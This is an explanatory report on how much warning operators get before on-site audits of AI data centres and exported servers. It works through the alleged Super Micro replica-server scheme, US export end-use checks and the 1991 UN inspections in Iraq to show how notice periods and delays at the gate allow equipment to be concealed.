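# Notice and access rules for on-site audits of AI compute and data centres

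## How warning time lets equipment be moved or hidden

In an on-site audit of AI compute (processing power), outside inspectors visit a data centre to check what computing hardware it holds and, in some cases, what that hardware is doing. Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings that people can enter, so site visits are an obvious way to enforce rules on AI. But the operator nearly always learns of a visit before the inspectors reach the machines, and can use that time to take equipment out, bring equipment in or delete records. Notice and access rules determine how much warning the operator gets and what it may do before the inspectors reach the machines.

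### Inside an AI data centre

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Several share a server, a metal box with its own memory, storage and power supplies, and servers slide into tall steel racks that stand in rows in the data hall. NVIDIA, the leading supplier of these chips, sells an eight-GPU server called the DGX B200 that weighs up to 142.4 kg and draws up to 14.3 kW through six locking power cords. Other cables connect it to the rest of its cluster, to storage and to the network staff use to manage it. The previous model, the DGX H100, weighs 130.45 kg, and NVIDIA's *White Space Infrastructure*, a guide for people who plan data halls, gives the weight of a rack of four as about 680 kg. Some servers are much lighter. Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications* lists a machine with B200 chips at about 92 kg.

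NVIDIA also sells a whole liquid-cooled rack as a single machine. The first of these, the GB200 NVL72, weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kW, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*. The 2026 version, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, plus nine trays of switches that link the GPUs. NVIDIA gives its weight as roughly 4,000 lb (1.8 tonnes). Racks like these need a building that can power and cool them. HPE says its version of the GB300, the model between those two, draws 132 to 140 kW, and that liquid removes about 90% of the heat. Lenovo describes the plumbing as a coolant distribution unit, a manifold at the back of the rack, quick disconnects, and cold plates on the processors. Schneider Electric (2025) has published a reference design for a single room with three clusters of 1,152 GPUs each, and much of it concerns the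 power and cooling plant.

A working data centre also produces records. Software logs which jobs ran on which chips, door controls and cameras record who enters, meters measure electricity use, and operators that rent out computing time keep accounts of each customer's use.

### Who audits, and what they look for

Several bodies have an interest in counting these machines. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and other countries. US officials also make end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter said it would be and is being used as the exporter said. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level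 Governance of AI Compute*, found that regulation in the EU, the US and the UK has relied on compute figures reported by developers themselves, and that none of the three has an independent technical means of checking them. Ansari adds that export controls depend on being able to confirm where chips went after the sale, but provide no means of doing so. Treaties on AI are a more distant prospect, and several proposals for them are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites.

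*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes what inspectors would do at a site. They would compare the identifiers on chips with a declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs, and check whether the site's total computing power is under an agreed limit. They would also look for unapproved chip models, signs of tampering and records of large training runs. The paper names two ways to evade these checks, concealing hardware and doctoring logs. An operator can prepare either well in advance, but one who has not done so needs some warning of the inspection.

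### Notice, delay and warning time

The *notice period* is the time between telling the inspected party of an inspection and the inspectors' planned arrival. The *access delay* is the further time between their arrival and their reaching the rooms, equipment or records they asked to see. *Warning time* is the two together, plus any head start from an earlier hint such as a visa application or a leak:

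warning time = notice period + access delay + head start

An operator with equipment to hide has until the inspectors get in, so any delay at the site adds to the notice period. Two hours' notice followed by a day of argument at the gate gives the operator 26 hours. In an unannounced inspection, the operator learns of the visit only when the inspectors arrive, but if they are kept in reception for three hours, the operator still has three hours to move or hide equipment.

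Auditors can be delayed at the door for legitimate reasons. A hall full of DGX H100 servers can exceed 98 decibels at a metre, so visitors need hearing protection. NVIDIA also recommends that, depending on the site's security policy, operators cage off the racks and admit only authorised service staff, so someone has to find the keys and an escort before auditors can enter. A workable rule would allow some delay but limit it, because unlimited delay would make the notice period almost meaningless.

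Staff have more warning time for the rooms that inspectors reach later in a visit. The access delay for the last room can be most of a working day, even if the site admits inspectors promptly. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers the case in which staff move chips during the inspection into areas that the inspectors have finished with or do not plan to visit.

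### Missing equipment and surplus equipment

An operator may be hiding either of two opposite things, and Baker proposes a separate kind of inspection for each.

In the first case, equipment that the operator declared is missing, perhaps because the operator sold the chips or sent them to a country that isn't allowed to have them. Warning time then lets the operator fill the empty racks before inspectors arrive. How much time the operator needs depends on what the inspectors will check. If they only count boxes, empty server cases will do, and the operator can keep some in a storeroom (the next section covers staged servers). If they read identifiers that the operator cannot forge, the operator has to bring back the original chips, perhaps from another continent, and a day's notice is of little use. In Baker's version of this check, inspectors choose a random sample of identifiers and ask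 the operator to produce those chips. Because an operator could claim to have shipped those chips the day before, Baker adds a minimum holding period between receiving chips and shipping them out.

In the other case, the operator has equipment on site that should not be there, either more chips than it declared or chips of a forbidden type. It only has to keep them out of sight. They could be among legitimate machines in a declared server room, in a room that supposedly holds no chips, or in a room missing from the plans. Baker's inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms and check selected identifiers, look through the other rooms, and compare the building with its declared layout.

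Removing surplus servers and bringing in substitutes call for different precautions at the door. Searching what leaves the building catches surplus servers but not incoming substitutes. An inspectorate concerned with smuggled chips will tend to worry about empty racks, and one concerned with secret training runs about full ones, so a rule drafted for one problem may not address the other.

Inspectors also cannot count chips by counting chassis, because the GPUs may have been removed. In Lenovo's B200 server, the eight GPUs sit together on a module that comes out of the chassis, and Lenovo's *Install the B200 GPU complex* calls for two people to lift it by its handles. From the aisle, a chassis without that module still looks like an AI server.

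### How long the evidence lasts

An operator can stop a running job with a command and delete a log file about as quickly. An hour's warning is ample time to do either, and so is the time auditors take to walk from reception to the control room.

A copy of the records may survive if another party holds it. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record each customer's chip types, chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and for running the service. These records are hard to erase discreetly if the customer under investigation and the company that owns the building are different firms. If they are the same firm, or if the chips are on the user's own premises, there may be no second copy. Electricity meters are more likely to provide an independent record, at least where a utility owns them, but their readings are coarse. Meter readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from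 a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often a power-based test would raise a false alarm.

Servers take longer to dispose of than files. NVIDIA's guidance for installing or removing a DGX H100 calls for a wheeled server lift rated for at least 350 lb (159 kg). The route to the loading dock must also be strong enough to bear the load. Staff must first shut the server down and unplug it. Liquid cooling adds work. For a GB300 rack, Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* specify two coolant containers, a transfer pump, an air compressor, a nitrogen cylinder, a lift and a spill kit. They also call for either a Lenovo-certified technician or someone who has the full technical information and accepts the risk. These instructions are meant to keep the equipment working, and an operator in a hurry might skip some of the steps and ruin some of the trays.

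Compute trays are getting quicker to handle, though it is hard to say by how much. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that one GB300 compute tray took about 100 minutes to assemble, and NVIDIA says the cable-free Vera Rubin tray takes five. Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* describes a demonstration where reporters saw the newer tray assembled "in a matter of minutes". These are assembly times, not the time a technician needs to remove a tray from a working rack. But the Vera Rubin tray plugs into its connectors as it slides into the rack, and NVIDIA claims the same gain for servicing as for assembly, so a notice period set for 2024 hardware is probably too long for 2026 hardware.

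Removing equipment also leaves records. NVIDIA calls for door controls that an auditor can examine and cameras that record what each person does in the hall. The controller inside a DGX B200 raises an alert when two of its six power cords lose power. The operator holds these records and can destroy them, but a gap in the camera footage that exactly matches the notice period would be hard to explain.

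Operators can't strip the busbars and coolant loops out of a large hall between a telephone call and an inspector's arrival, so the building, power connections and pipework still show how many chips the hall could run. If a room has cooling for 140 kW at each rack position but no racks, inspectors have reason to ask why, though the operator may be waiting for a delivery or halfway through an upgrade. To find out which chips were there last week and what they were computing, inspectors need the servers and the logs.

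### Emptying a site of 10,000 chips

The condition for hiding hardware is simple to state: concealment succeeds if the warning time exceeds the time needed to hide enough equipment. If the operator must hide *n* servers, needs *s* hours to get started, and can then move *r* servers an hour, the requirement is

warning time > *s* + *n*/*r*

where *r* is the pace of the slowest stage in the chain from rack to hiding place.

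If a site held 10,000 chips in 1,250 eight-chip servers, 20 crews each removing two servers an hour would clear 40 servers an hour. The number of crews and their pace are assumptions for illustration, since NVIDIA's guidance gives no removal time. At that rate, the crews could remove 80 servers (6.4% of the site) with two hours of warning and 960 (about 77%) with 24 hours. Removing all the servers would take a little over 31 hours.

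On these numbers, the hall would still be nearly full after two hours but nearly empty after a day. The crews' work is only the first stage. If every server were a DGX B200 at its maximum weight, the load would be 178 tonnes, all of which would have to go through a loading bay, onto trucks and into another building. The table varies those conditions, again with invented figures.

| Conditions | Servers per hour | Out in 2 hours | Out in 24 hours | Time to clear the site |
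|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 crews, no other limit | 40 | 80 (6.4%) | 960 (77%) | 31 hours |
| Same, but the crews need an hour to assemble | 40 | 40 (3.2%) | 920 (74%) | 32 hours |
| One loading bay, which fills a truck with 20 servers each hour | 20 | 40 (3.2%) | 480 (38%) | 62.5 hours |
| Same bay, and a warehouse with room for 300 servers | 20 until full | 40 (3.2%) | 300 (24%) | never |
| 60 crews and enough bays, trucks and space | 120 | 240 (19%) | all | 10.4 hours |

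With a single bay, the operator can use only 10 of 20 crews. Trucks can also limit the rate. Four trucks that each carry 20 servers and take three hours per round trip move an average of about 27 servers an hour, however many bays there are. An inspectorate that knows the number of bays and the width of the corridors can make a reasonable estimate of *r* before sending a team, which is one reason to get floor plans early.

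If the operator hides the servers in the same building, the loading bay and trucks no longer limit the pace. The operator could again move 40 servers an hour, or more, to a plant room down the corridor because the trip is shorter. Baker would therefore post inspectors at the exits of individual rooms as well as at the site exits. A movement freeze, which is a duty not to move specified equipment from a stated moment until the inspection ends, addresses the same weakness. The missile treaties discussed later in the report used one.

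The figure for clearing the whole site can overstate the time a violator needs, because few violators would need to clear it. Suppose the operator has declared 9,000 of the 10,000 chips. The surplus is then 125 servers, which 20 crews can remove in three hours and eight minutes if nothing else delays them. Two hours of warning would leave 45 undeclared servers in the hall for the inspectors to find, but adding a 70-minute access delay would leave none. With a surplus of this size, a 24-hour notice period offers no useful protection, and even a two-hour rule works only if somebody also enforces a limit on how long inspectors wait at the gate.

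Rack-scale machines also change how quickly chips can be removed. Each crew in the example removes two eight-chip servers an hour, or 16 chips. A Vera Rubin rack holds 72 chips, so a crew that can disconnect one and roll it away in less than four and a half hours removes chips faster. Whether a crew can do this depends mostly on the floor, the lifts and the loading dock, which at many sites were strong enough for the rack's delivery.

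Emptying racks faster also takes more people, all of whom know that the company did it the night before an inspection. Twenty crews of two make 40 such people, and 60 crews make 120, before counting the drivers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Short notice forces an operator with much to hide to involve more of them. It may also force the operator to keep crews and trucks standing by, which employees could notice.

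The removal would also show up in the site's electricity records, because taking out 960 servers cuts the maximum load of about 17.9 MW by 13.7 MW. Stopping the workload would also reduce the load, so a drop alone does not prove that servers were removed. But a drop that begins an hour after notification gives an inspector good reason to ask for the camera footage.

### Where short notice does not help

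Short notice helps only at sites the inspectors know about, so Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem from the undeclared use of known ones. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for hidden sites with infrared satellite images, which pick up waste heat, and with customs records, which may reveal more chips entering a region than its declared sites could use. They also note that an operator can counter detection by building underground or discharging the heat into a large body of water. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence services may do better. Baker and colleagues say that none of these three requires new technology, though they rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Once a tip has identified a building, the inspectors need a right to go there, and warning time matters again.

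Inspecting equipment also cannot reveal a violation that ended long before the visit. If a company completed a forbidden training run in spring, inspectors who arrive in autumn, with or without notice, will find the declared number of chips in the declared racks. The trained model fits on a few storage drives and may be anywhere. Frequent visits at random times help a little, since inspectors could catch a run that uses thousands of chips for months at any point while it lasts. Afterwards only records can reveal the run, and it may not stand out in them. Ansari cites about 3,600 kWh a day for the training of BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022. That is an average of 150 kW, slightly more than one GB300 rack uses today and less than 1% of the maximum load of the site in the example. A much larger run would be easier to detect in a site's total consumption, unless the site was also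 busy with legitimate work at the time.

Corrupt inspectors can also defeat the notice rule. An inspector who tells the operator the date a week ahead adds a week to the warning time, whatever notice period the agreement sets, and one who signs for servers he never saw makes the timing irrelevant. The inspectorate can counter this by limiting how many people know the schedule, sending inspectors in pairs, rotating them between sites, and requiring them to bring back serial numbers and photographs that a colleague can check against the inventory.

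## US checks on exported AI servers: staged replicas and delayed visits

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. According to the indictment, warehouses in Southeast Asia were twice stocked with replica servers before an inspection, first for Super Micro's own auditor and then for a BIS officer. One man has pleaded guilty, one denies the charges and one has not appeared in court. Most of the account below therefore consists of prosecutors' allegations that no jury has yet heard.

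### The Super Micro case

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to Company-1 through Taiwan. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China, though nobody involved had a licence to export them there.

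The orders grew quickly. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* that Company-1 was already Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in revenue. In January 2025 the US government announced further restrictions, due to start on 13 May. Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May alone.

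Super Micro's compliance team noticed the growth. It put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false lease agreements that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

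For the first audit, in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, who was a Super Micro employee. A second, more rigorous audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors say Sun and Chang prepared for it by putting dummy servers, non-working physical copies in Super Micro boxes, in Company-1's warehouses. The real machines had already left for China. According to Gerut, Sun said the job would need about 100 people as well as forklift operators, and he arranged meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. The compliance worker assigned to inspect the servers was allegedly off site, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Sun then told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly replied "That's spectacular!" and was placing new orders within days.

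In December 2025 BIS sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification, an end-use check made after delivery. According to the Justice Department, before the officer arrived, Sun and a broker unpacked some of the same dummies in a warehouse, used a hair dryer to remove and reapply labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and the dummies, and repacked everything. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Gerut adds that Sun allegedly met the officer under the name "Michael", claimed to work for Company-1's law firm, and answered the officer's questions. The Justice Department, which brought charges three months later, calls the staging an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the officer believed it.

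Accounts differ on the number of replicas. The Justice Department says there were "thousands", Gerut reports that hundreds were staged for the August audit, and Sun allegedly gave a count of 2,107 units in a message. Company-1 probably bought more than 2,107 units in total. Dividing $2.5 billion by 2,107 gives about $1.2 million each, well above the usual price of an eight-GPU server, and some of the orders came after August.

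Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, under a deal with prosecutors, and that his sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. According to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Sun's plea settles his guilt on those four counts, but it does not prove the case against Liaw or confirm every detail of the indictment.

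### How much notice the two visits gave

The Justice Department's announcement does not give the notice period for either visit, so the preparations are the best evidence. The August audit must have been announced at least several days ahead, and perhaps weeks, because the preparations involved a hotel, a shuttle bus and about 100 workers. The notice for the December check is harder to judge. Two men relabelling boxes could have done useful work in an afternoon, so the recorded activity is consistent with either a day's notice or a month's.

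The replicas took longer to prepare than either staging. Somebody had to design and build them and obtain boxes, and all of this could happen before anyone announced an audit. By December the replicas had existed for at least four months. The remaining work was to get enough of them into the right building with the right labels, and a shorter notice period could have interrupted only that part.

A rough calculation shows how much of the staging shorter notice could have prevented. If two people need half an hour to unpack a replica, label it and reseal the box, Sun's 100 workers, working in pairs, would finish 100 replicas an hour and all 2,107 in about 21 hours. (The half-hour is an invented figure, like the paces in the previous section.) With a day's notice, they could stage all of them. With two hours' notice, they could stage 200, or 9.5%, and only if the workers and replicas were already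 at the warehouse.

Any of the 100 people could have revealed the scheme, but the Justice Department did not mention an informant among them in its announcement. The organisers evidently thought the chance to place new orders justified paying the bus fares.

### What an unannounced visit would have caught

What an unannounced visit would have found depends on its timing. Soon after a delivery, Company-1 might have passed because the real servers were still in the warehouse, waiting to be put in unmarked boxes. Once the replicas were in place, it would also have passed if the inspector only counted boxes. A visit would have been useful after the real servers had gone and before the replicas were ready. For the servers that went to China in April and May 2025, that gap may have lasted until shortly before the August audit. A single surprise visit could easily have missed it, and several at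 random dates would have had a better chance of catching it.

Company-1 could also have left the replicas standing permanently. An unannounced visit alone would not have exposed them then, so inspectors also need to test the goods.

The relabelling in December suggests that this warehouse was not always ready for inspection. Sun and the broker may have been matching the dummies to the serial numbers that BIS meant to check, although the published account does not explain the purpose. If so, they knew the sample in advance as well as the visit, and the deception would have been much harder if the officer had produced the list only on arrival. At the pace assumed above, two people working together would need 25 hours to relabel 50 machines. They could still have tried it while the officer waited in an office, so the officer should not reveal the list until the access delay is over.

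A sticker is weak evidence of what is inside a box, even when the inspector chooses the box. Labels that tear when peeled off would make swaps harder, but opening the boxes is better. If one box in ten held a replica, opening 22 at random would find at least one about 90% of the time, and if every box held a replica, opening one would be enough. An inspector can open 22 boxes in an afternoon. Recognising a replica is harder. Prosecutors describe the replicas as physical copies of the servers, so the inspector would have to take off the lid and know what the GPU module should look like.

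Trying to turn on a server will reveal whether it is a non-working dummy. Company-1 avoided this test by presenting the servers as goods in storage, where nobody expects to see them running. An ordinary warehouse may not have enough power to run thousands of servers at once, but an auditor can test just a few. Company-1 could have let the auditor choose some boxes and travel with them to a powered room, then started the servers there one at a time. Once a server is running, the auditor can compare the serial numbers stored in its electronics with those on the label. Attestation, discussed at the end of the report, makes a server's identity much harder to fake.

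The auditor should also have asked why the servers were in boxes. Companies buy AI servers to use or rent out, and one sitting in a warehouse earns nothing while newer models come onto the market. Company-1 might have offered an innocent explanation, such as a delayed data centre, and the false leases would have helped support it.

Checking the leases with someone other than the tenant could have exposed them as false, which an unannounced visit alone would not have done. If all 2,107 units had drawn as much power as a DGX B200, they would have needed about 30 MW before cooling. A landlord or electricity company could have said whether Company-1 had contracted for anything close to that, and the auditor could have visited the building named in the lease to see whether it had the necessary busbars and pipework.

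Unannounced visits also don't help when the auditor sides with the company being inspected. Arriving without notice might have made it harder for Company-1 to entertain the auditor in August, but an auditor willing to accept entertainment can usually do so at another time. Chang, who allegedly helped choose the first auditor, worked for the company whose sales depended on the result. Sales staff should have no say in who inspects their customers and no power to lift a hold imposed by the compliance team.

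Gerut recounts that Super Micro set up an in-house export control programme before it was charged with illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and that it pleaded guilty in 2006. None of its founders faced charges. Nearly two decades later, the programme flagged Company-1 and put its orders on hold, but the hold did not last. An outside auditor who reported to BIS as well as to Super Micro would have been harder for the sales side to overrule, but would still have needed to open the boxes.

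The problem of "Michael" is smaller and easy to fix. The BIS officer could have asked for identification and called the law firm. An unannounced visit would also have helped, because Sun would have had to be at the warehouse already to meet the officer. The officer might instead have met a warehouse manager with no rehearsed answers.

The camera footage showed two people changing the labels, so an officer with the right to see the last few days of recordings, and time to skim them, might have detected the December staging on the day from the footage alone. The previous section suggested looking for gaps in footage from the notice period, but this footage apparently had none.

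### Why the host government can control the date

Super Micro could send an auditor to a customer whenever the customer agreed, but a BIS officer who wants to visit a warehouse abroad usually has to deal with the host government too. The officer has no police powers there and cannot force entry or seize servers. If the host government wants to approve the visit first or send its own officials along, the officer has to wait until it is ready. The United States can restrict future exports to the company, but that matters much less to a company set up to make a few large purchases and vanish than to one that depends on American technology.

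China has used its control over these checks more than most countries have. US officials need the Chinese government's approval for each end-use check, and a check has to take place within 180 days of shipment. A former US official has described visits that lasted half a day. China went more than two years without a check before October 2022.

Each of these terms affects what a visit can find. The government must approve the visit, so someone outside BIS knows about it well in advance. The ministry handling the request may tell the company, and BIS cannot rely on it to keep the visit secret. The company may therefore have time to prepare even if BIS never contacts it.

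The 180-day limit gives a smuggler a date after which a shipment is safe from inspection. It also made the long gap in checks more damaging. If no checks took place for two years, then by the time they resumed, the agreed terms no longer allowed BIS to inspect anything shipped in roughly the first 18 months.

In a half-day visit of four hours, an inspector who spends five minutes on each server can read 48 labels, which is too few for a full inventory of a large site. The sample of 22 boxes from the earlier example would allow almost 11 minutes a box, which is probably enough to open each one and look inside. If the host keeps the inspector waiting for two hours, that falls to under six minutes. When the length of a visit is fixed, an access delay shortens the inspection as well as giving the operator more time to prepare.

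BIS's staffing also affects how much warning companies get before a visit. An officer based in the region can reach a warehouse by car or on a short flight, while one who comes from Washington may need a visa and a longer absence from the office, both of which can alert people to a coming visit. An agency with few officers also tends to book visits well ahead and group them into trips, so the second company on the route may hear about the trip from the first.

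The United States can ask for inspection rights before it approves an export of AI servers. BIS's validated end-user programme lets approved buyers receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. When BIS extended the programme to data centres in 2024, it required applicants to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS can attach similar conditions to an ordinary licence, including a maximum notice period and a right to open boxes. However, a company's promise does not bind its government, which could take two months to approve a visit even if the buyer had agreed in good faith to two hours' notice.

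### A 60-day deadline for refusals

In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy for host governments that delay end-use checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days after the request, BIS starts the process of adding the company due to be checked to its Unverified List. Once the company is listed, exporters can no longer use licence exceptions to supply it. For goods that need no licence, they must first obtain a signed statement from the company, which includes an agreement to cooperate with end-use checks. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply companies on that list with most American goods, and BIS often refuses it.

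The company is thus penalised for its government's delay. This can be unfair to an honest company, which may want the visit as much as BIS does, but it also gives the company a reason to lobby the ministry. BIS completed more than 130 checks in the following year. The policy probably explains much of the increase, but not all of it, because China also abandoned its strict Covid restrictions in December 2022, two months after the policy began, which made travel easier.

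The number of completed checks is also a poor guide to what they could have found. In the previous section's example, a site with 1,250 servers and a single loading bay took 62.5 hours to empty, so an operator could do that 23 times in the 1,440 hours before a 60-day deadline. The operator might also use the time to bring diverted servers back from another country or have replicas made. The policy deals fairly well with refusal but does nothing to prevent concealment, because a government can meet the deadline by allowing a check on day 59, which leaves the company 59 days to prepare.

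The deadline also fits poorly with the 180-day limit on visits in China. BIS has to request a visit within 120 days of shipment for the first 60-day stage to end while a visit is still allowed, and within 60 days for both stages to end in time. If it asks on day 150, the government only has to stall for 30 days to prevent the visit. BIS can still list the company after that, but it can no longer inspect those servers.

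Cutting the deadline to two days would be unrealistic, since even a helpful ministry has to find an official and arrange transport. BIS could instead, for example, request permission to visit any of 20 companies during a particular fortnight and name the company on the morning of the visit. The government would still have its 60 days to agree. The companies might all learn the dates, but any with something to hide would have to keep its warehouse staged for the full two weeks. China would have to accept this arrangement and has no obvious reason to do so.

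The Unverified List works poorly against a company like the alleged Company-1. If the company exists only to pass servers to somebody else, its owners can abandon it and place the next order under a new name. Listing is a more serious threat to a large firm that has its own engineers and data centres and expects to buy American chips for years.

### Serial numbers in loan filings

Some evidence emerges without a warehouse visit. In one case, serial numbers listed in loan filings linked exported servers to Shanghai. A lender that accepts servers as security has its own reason to record accurate serial numbers, because it needs to know which machines it can seize if the borrower stops paying, and a borrower who gives false numbers is deceiving the lender.

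Officials can read a lender's filing without notifying the operator or asking the host government to approve a date. Staff who could empty a warehouse the night before an inspection would struggle to withdraw a document that a lender submitted months earlier and still relies on. However, such records appear only when somebody borrows against the equipment, and by then the servers are probably installed and working. Prosecutors can use the records, and officials can cite them to stop the next shipment, but neither use recovers the chips.

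Filings would be more useful if BIS routinely compared them with the on-site records of its officers and exporters' auditors. In the scheme alleged against Liaw and Sun, the real server went to China while a dummy carrying a serial number stayed in Southeast Asia. If the real server kept its number and its new owner pledged it to a bank, the same number would appear in records from two countries. An analyst could find that match without travelling, provided the warehouse auditor had recorded the serial numbers as well as counting the boxes.

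## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: inspections with a right to go anywhere

Unlike BIS officers, who usually need a foreign government's consent to look inside a warehouse, the inspectors who went to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had the right to enter any site at any time. The UN Security Council had given them this right, and Iraq had accepted it as a condition of the ceasefire. But Iraqi guards kept them waiting at gates, sometimes for days. On 28 June 1991, near Fallujah, nearly 100 trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium left through a back exit while the inspectors argued at the front.

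### What the Security Council granted

UN Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear weapons material, its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA took on the nuclear inspections and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took on the rest. UNSCOM could also designate undeclared sites for inspection. In the Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991), the French ambassador says the inspectors have a right of access "at any time and in any place", and traces it to a plan that the Council had approved that month in Resolution 699.

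Ordinary nuclear inspections gave much less access. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne, who led one of the 1991 inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that those visits were limited to not much more than a quarter of the site. A state that joins a treaty helps to decide how much inspectors may see, and it can usually withdraw. But Iraq had little say in the terms of the 1991 inspections, because it had lost a war and was under sanctions. What the IAEA had missed at Tuwaitha later led to the wider nuclear access rules covered in the next section.

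The first team arrived in mid-May with permission to inspect everything but found little left, because Iraqi crews had removed the equipment and burned records. Thorne reports that they had also damaged some buildings further after the bombing and scattered debris from elsewhere over the remains.

The buildings still held evidence of what Iraq had tried to hide. At Tarmiya, a hall that Iraq said was for making transformers had a power supply of more than 100 MW. The inspectors' report, issued as the United Nations' *Note du Secrétaire général* (1991), also describes two workshops near Tuwaitha that the war had not damaged. Iraqi crews had emptied them and removed parts of the concrete floor, but had left behind a strongly magnetised overhead crane. The inspectors concluded that Iraq had tested large magnets there.

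### Three days at Abu Ghraib

Those magnets belonged to calutrons, machines that separate the two main types of uranium atom. A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The heavier atoms follow a slightly wider curve than the lighter ones, which are needed for a bomb, and land in a different collector. Soon after the first team left, American satellites photographed Iraqi crews digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha. A second team arrived on 22 June to look for them.

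Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, had told inspectors to give Iraq at least 24 hours' notice of their visits, and 48 if possible. David Kay, who took over the second team on 26 June, said in a 2000 oral-history interview for the United Nations that an IAEA inspection was never a surprise because the country always knew where the inspectors were going.

On 23 June the team asked to enter an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, and Iraqi officers refused. They refused again on 25 June and opened the gate on 26 June, after the equipment had gone. The American delegate told the Security Council that crews had been removing the equipment throughout the standoff, and that the inspectors once had to step aside to let heavy moving machinery in.

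Kay recalled naming the site to the Iraqis on the evening before the first attempt, which would have given them about three and a half days' warning, compared with three days if there had been no notice. Iraq later complained that the notice was too short and that the visit fell on the festival of Eid, when officials were hard to reach. The British ambassador had already told the Security Council on 26 June that the holiday did not seem to have slowed the people moving the equipment.

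### The gate at Fallujah

According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992), cranes loaded dozens of the magnetic discs onto tank transporters, which took them to another camp six miles away. Satellites tracked the move, and Washington sent Kay the new location in a coded message through Bahrain. The newspaper puts each disc's weight at 40 tons, about as much as 250 of the NVIDIA servers in the first section, but this did little to prevent the move.

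Kay had concluded that he would find nothing as long as he named the site a day ahead. On the evening of 27 June he told his Iraqi escorts only that he was going "toward" a base the team had already visited. The next morning his driver followed the escorts' cars until they had passed the gate Kay wanted, then made a U-turn across the highway median. Kay reached the guard without an escort, while most of his own team was still on the bus.

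The accounts of what followed give the order of events but hardly any times. Wireless File's *US to send special mission to Baghdad to discuss the latest clash* (1991), a US government news report, puts the refusal "early in the morning". Kay declared the base subject to inspection and demanded that nothing move. The commander said he needed permission from his superiors, but he let the inspectors put people on a water tower to watch the base. They could see loaded vehicles inside. Drivers then ran to the vehicles and began leaving by a southern exit. This happened after "some minutes", according to a letter from UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraqis Fire Shots to Bar U.N. Look at Suspect Site* (1991). Kay remembered the first dust clouds appearing 90 seconds into the team's video.

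He sent a few inspectors after the convoy, by a roundabout route through village markets. Iraqi soldiers fired into the air and tried to seize the cameras, but the inspectors still took their photographs. Thorne counts nearly 100 vehicles and Kay more than 85. In the rush the crews had left some of the equipment uncovered, and several trucks had stalled.

Satellite images had led the team to the right base but did not show a small emergency gate at the back. Analysts had assured Kay that the base had three entrances, all at the front, and that watching those would be enough. With six people he could not have surrounded the base, but one car sent round the fence on arrival might have found the gate before the trucks used it.

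The team gave no notice of the site and still nearly lost the equipment, because it was already on trucks. In the first section's formula, the start-up time (*s*) was close to zero, and only the rate at which trucks could pass through the gate limited the pace. If one truck left every 30 seconds (an invented figure), 90 trucks would be out in 45 minutes, which is less time than many honest sites would need to find an official with the authority to admit visitors.

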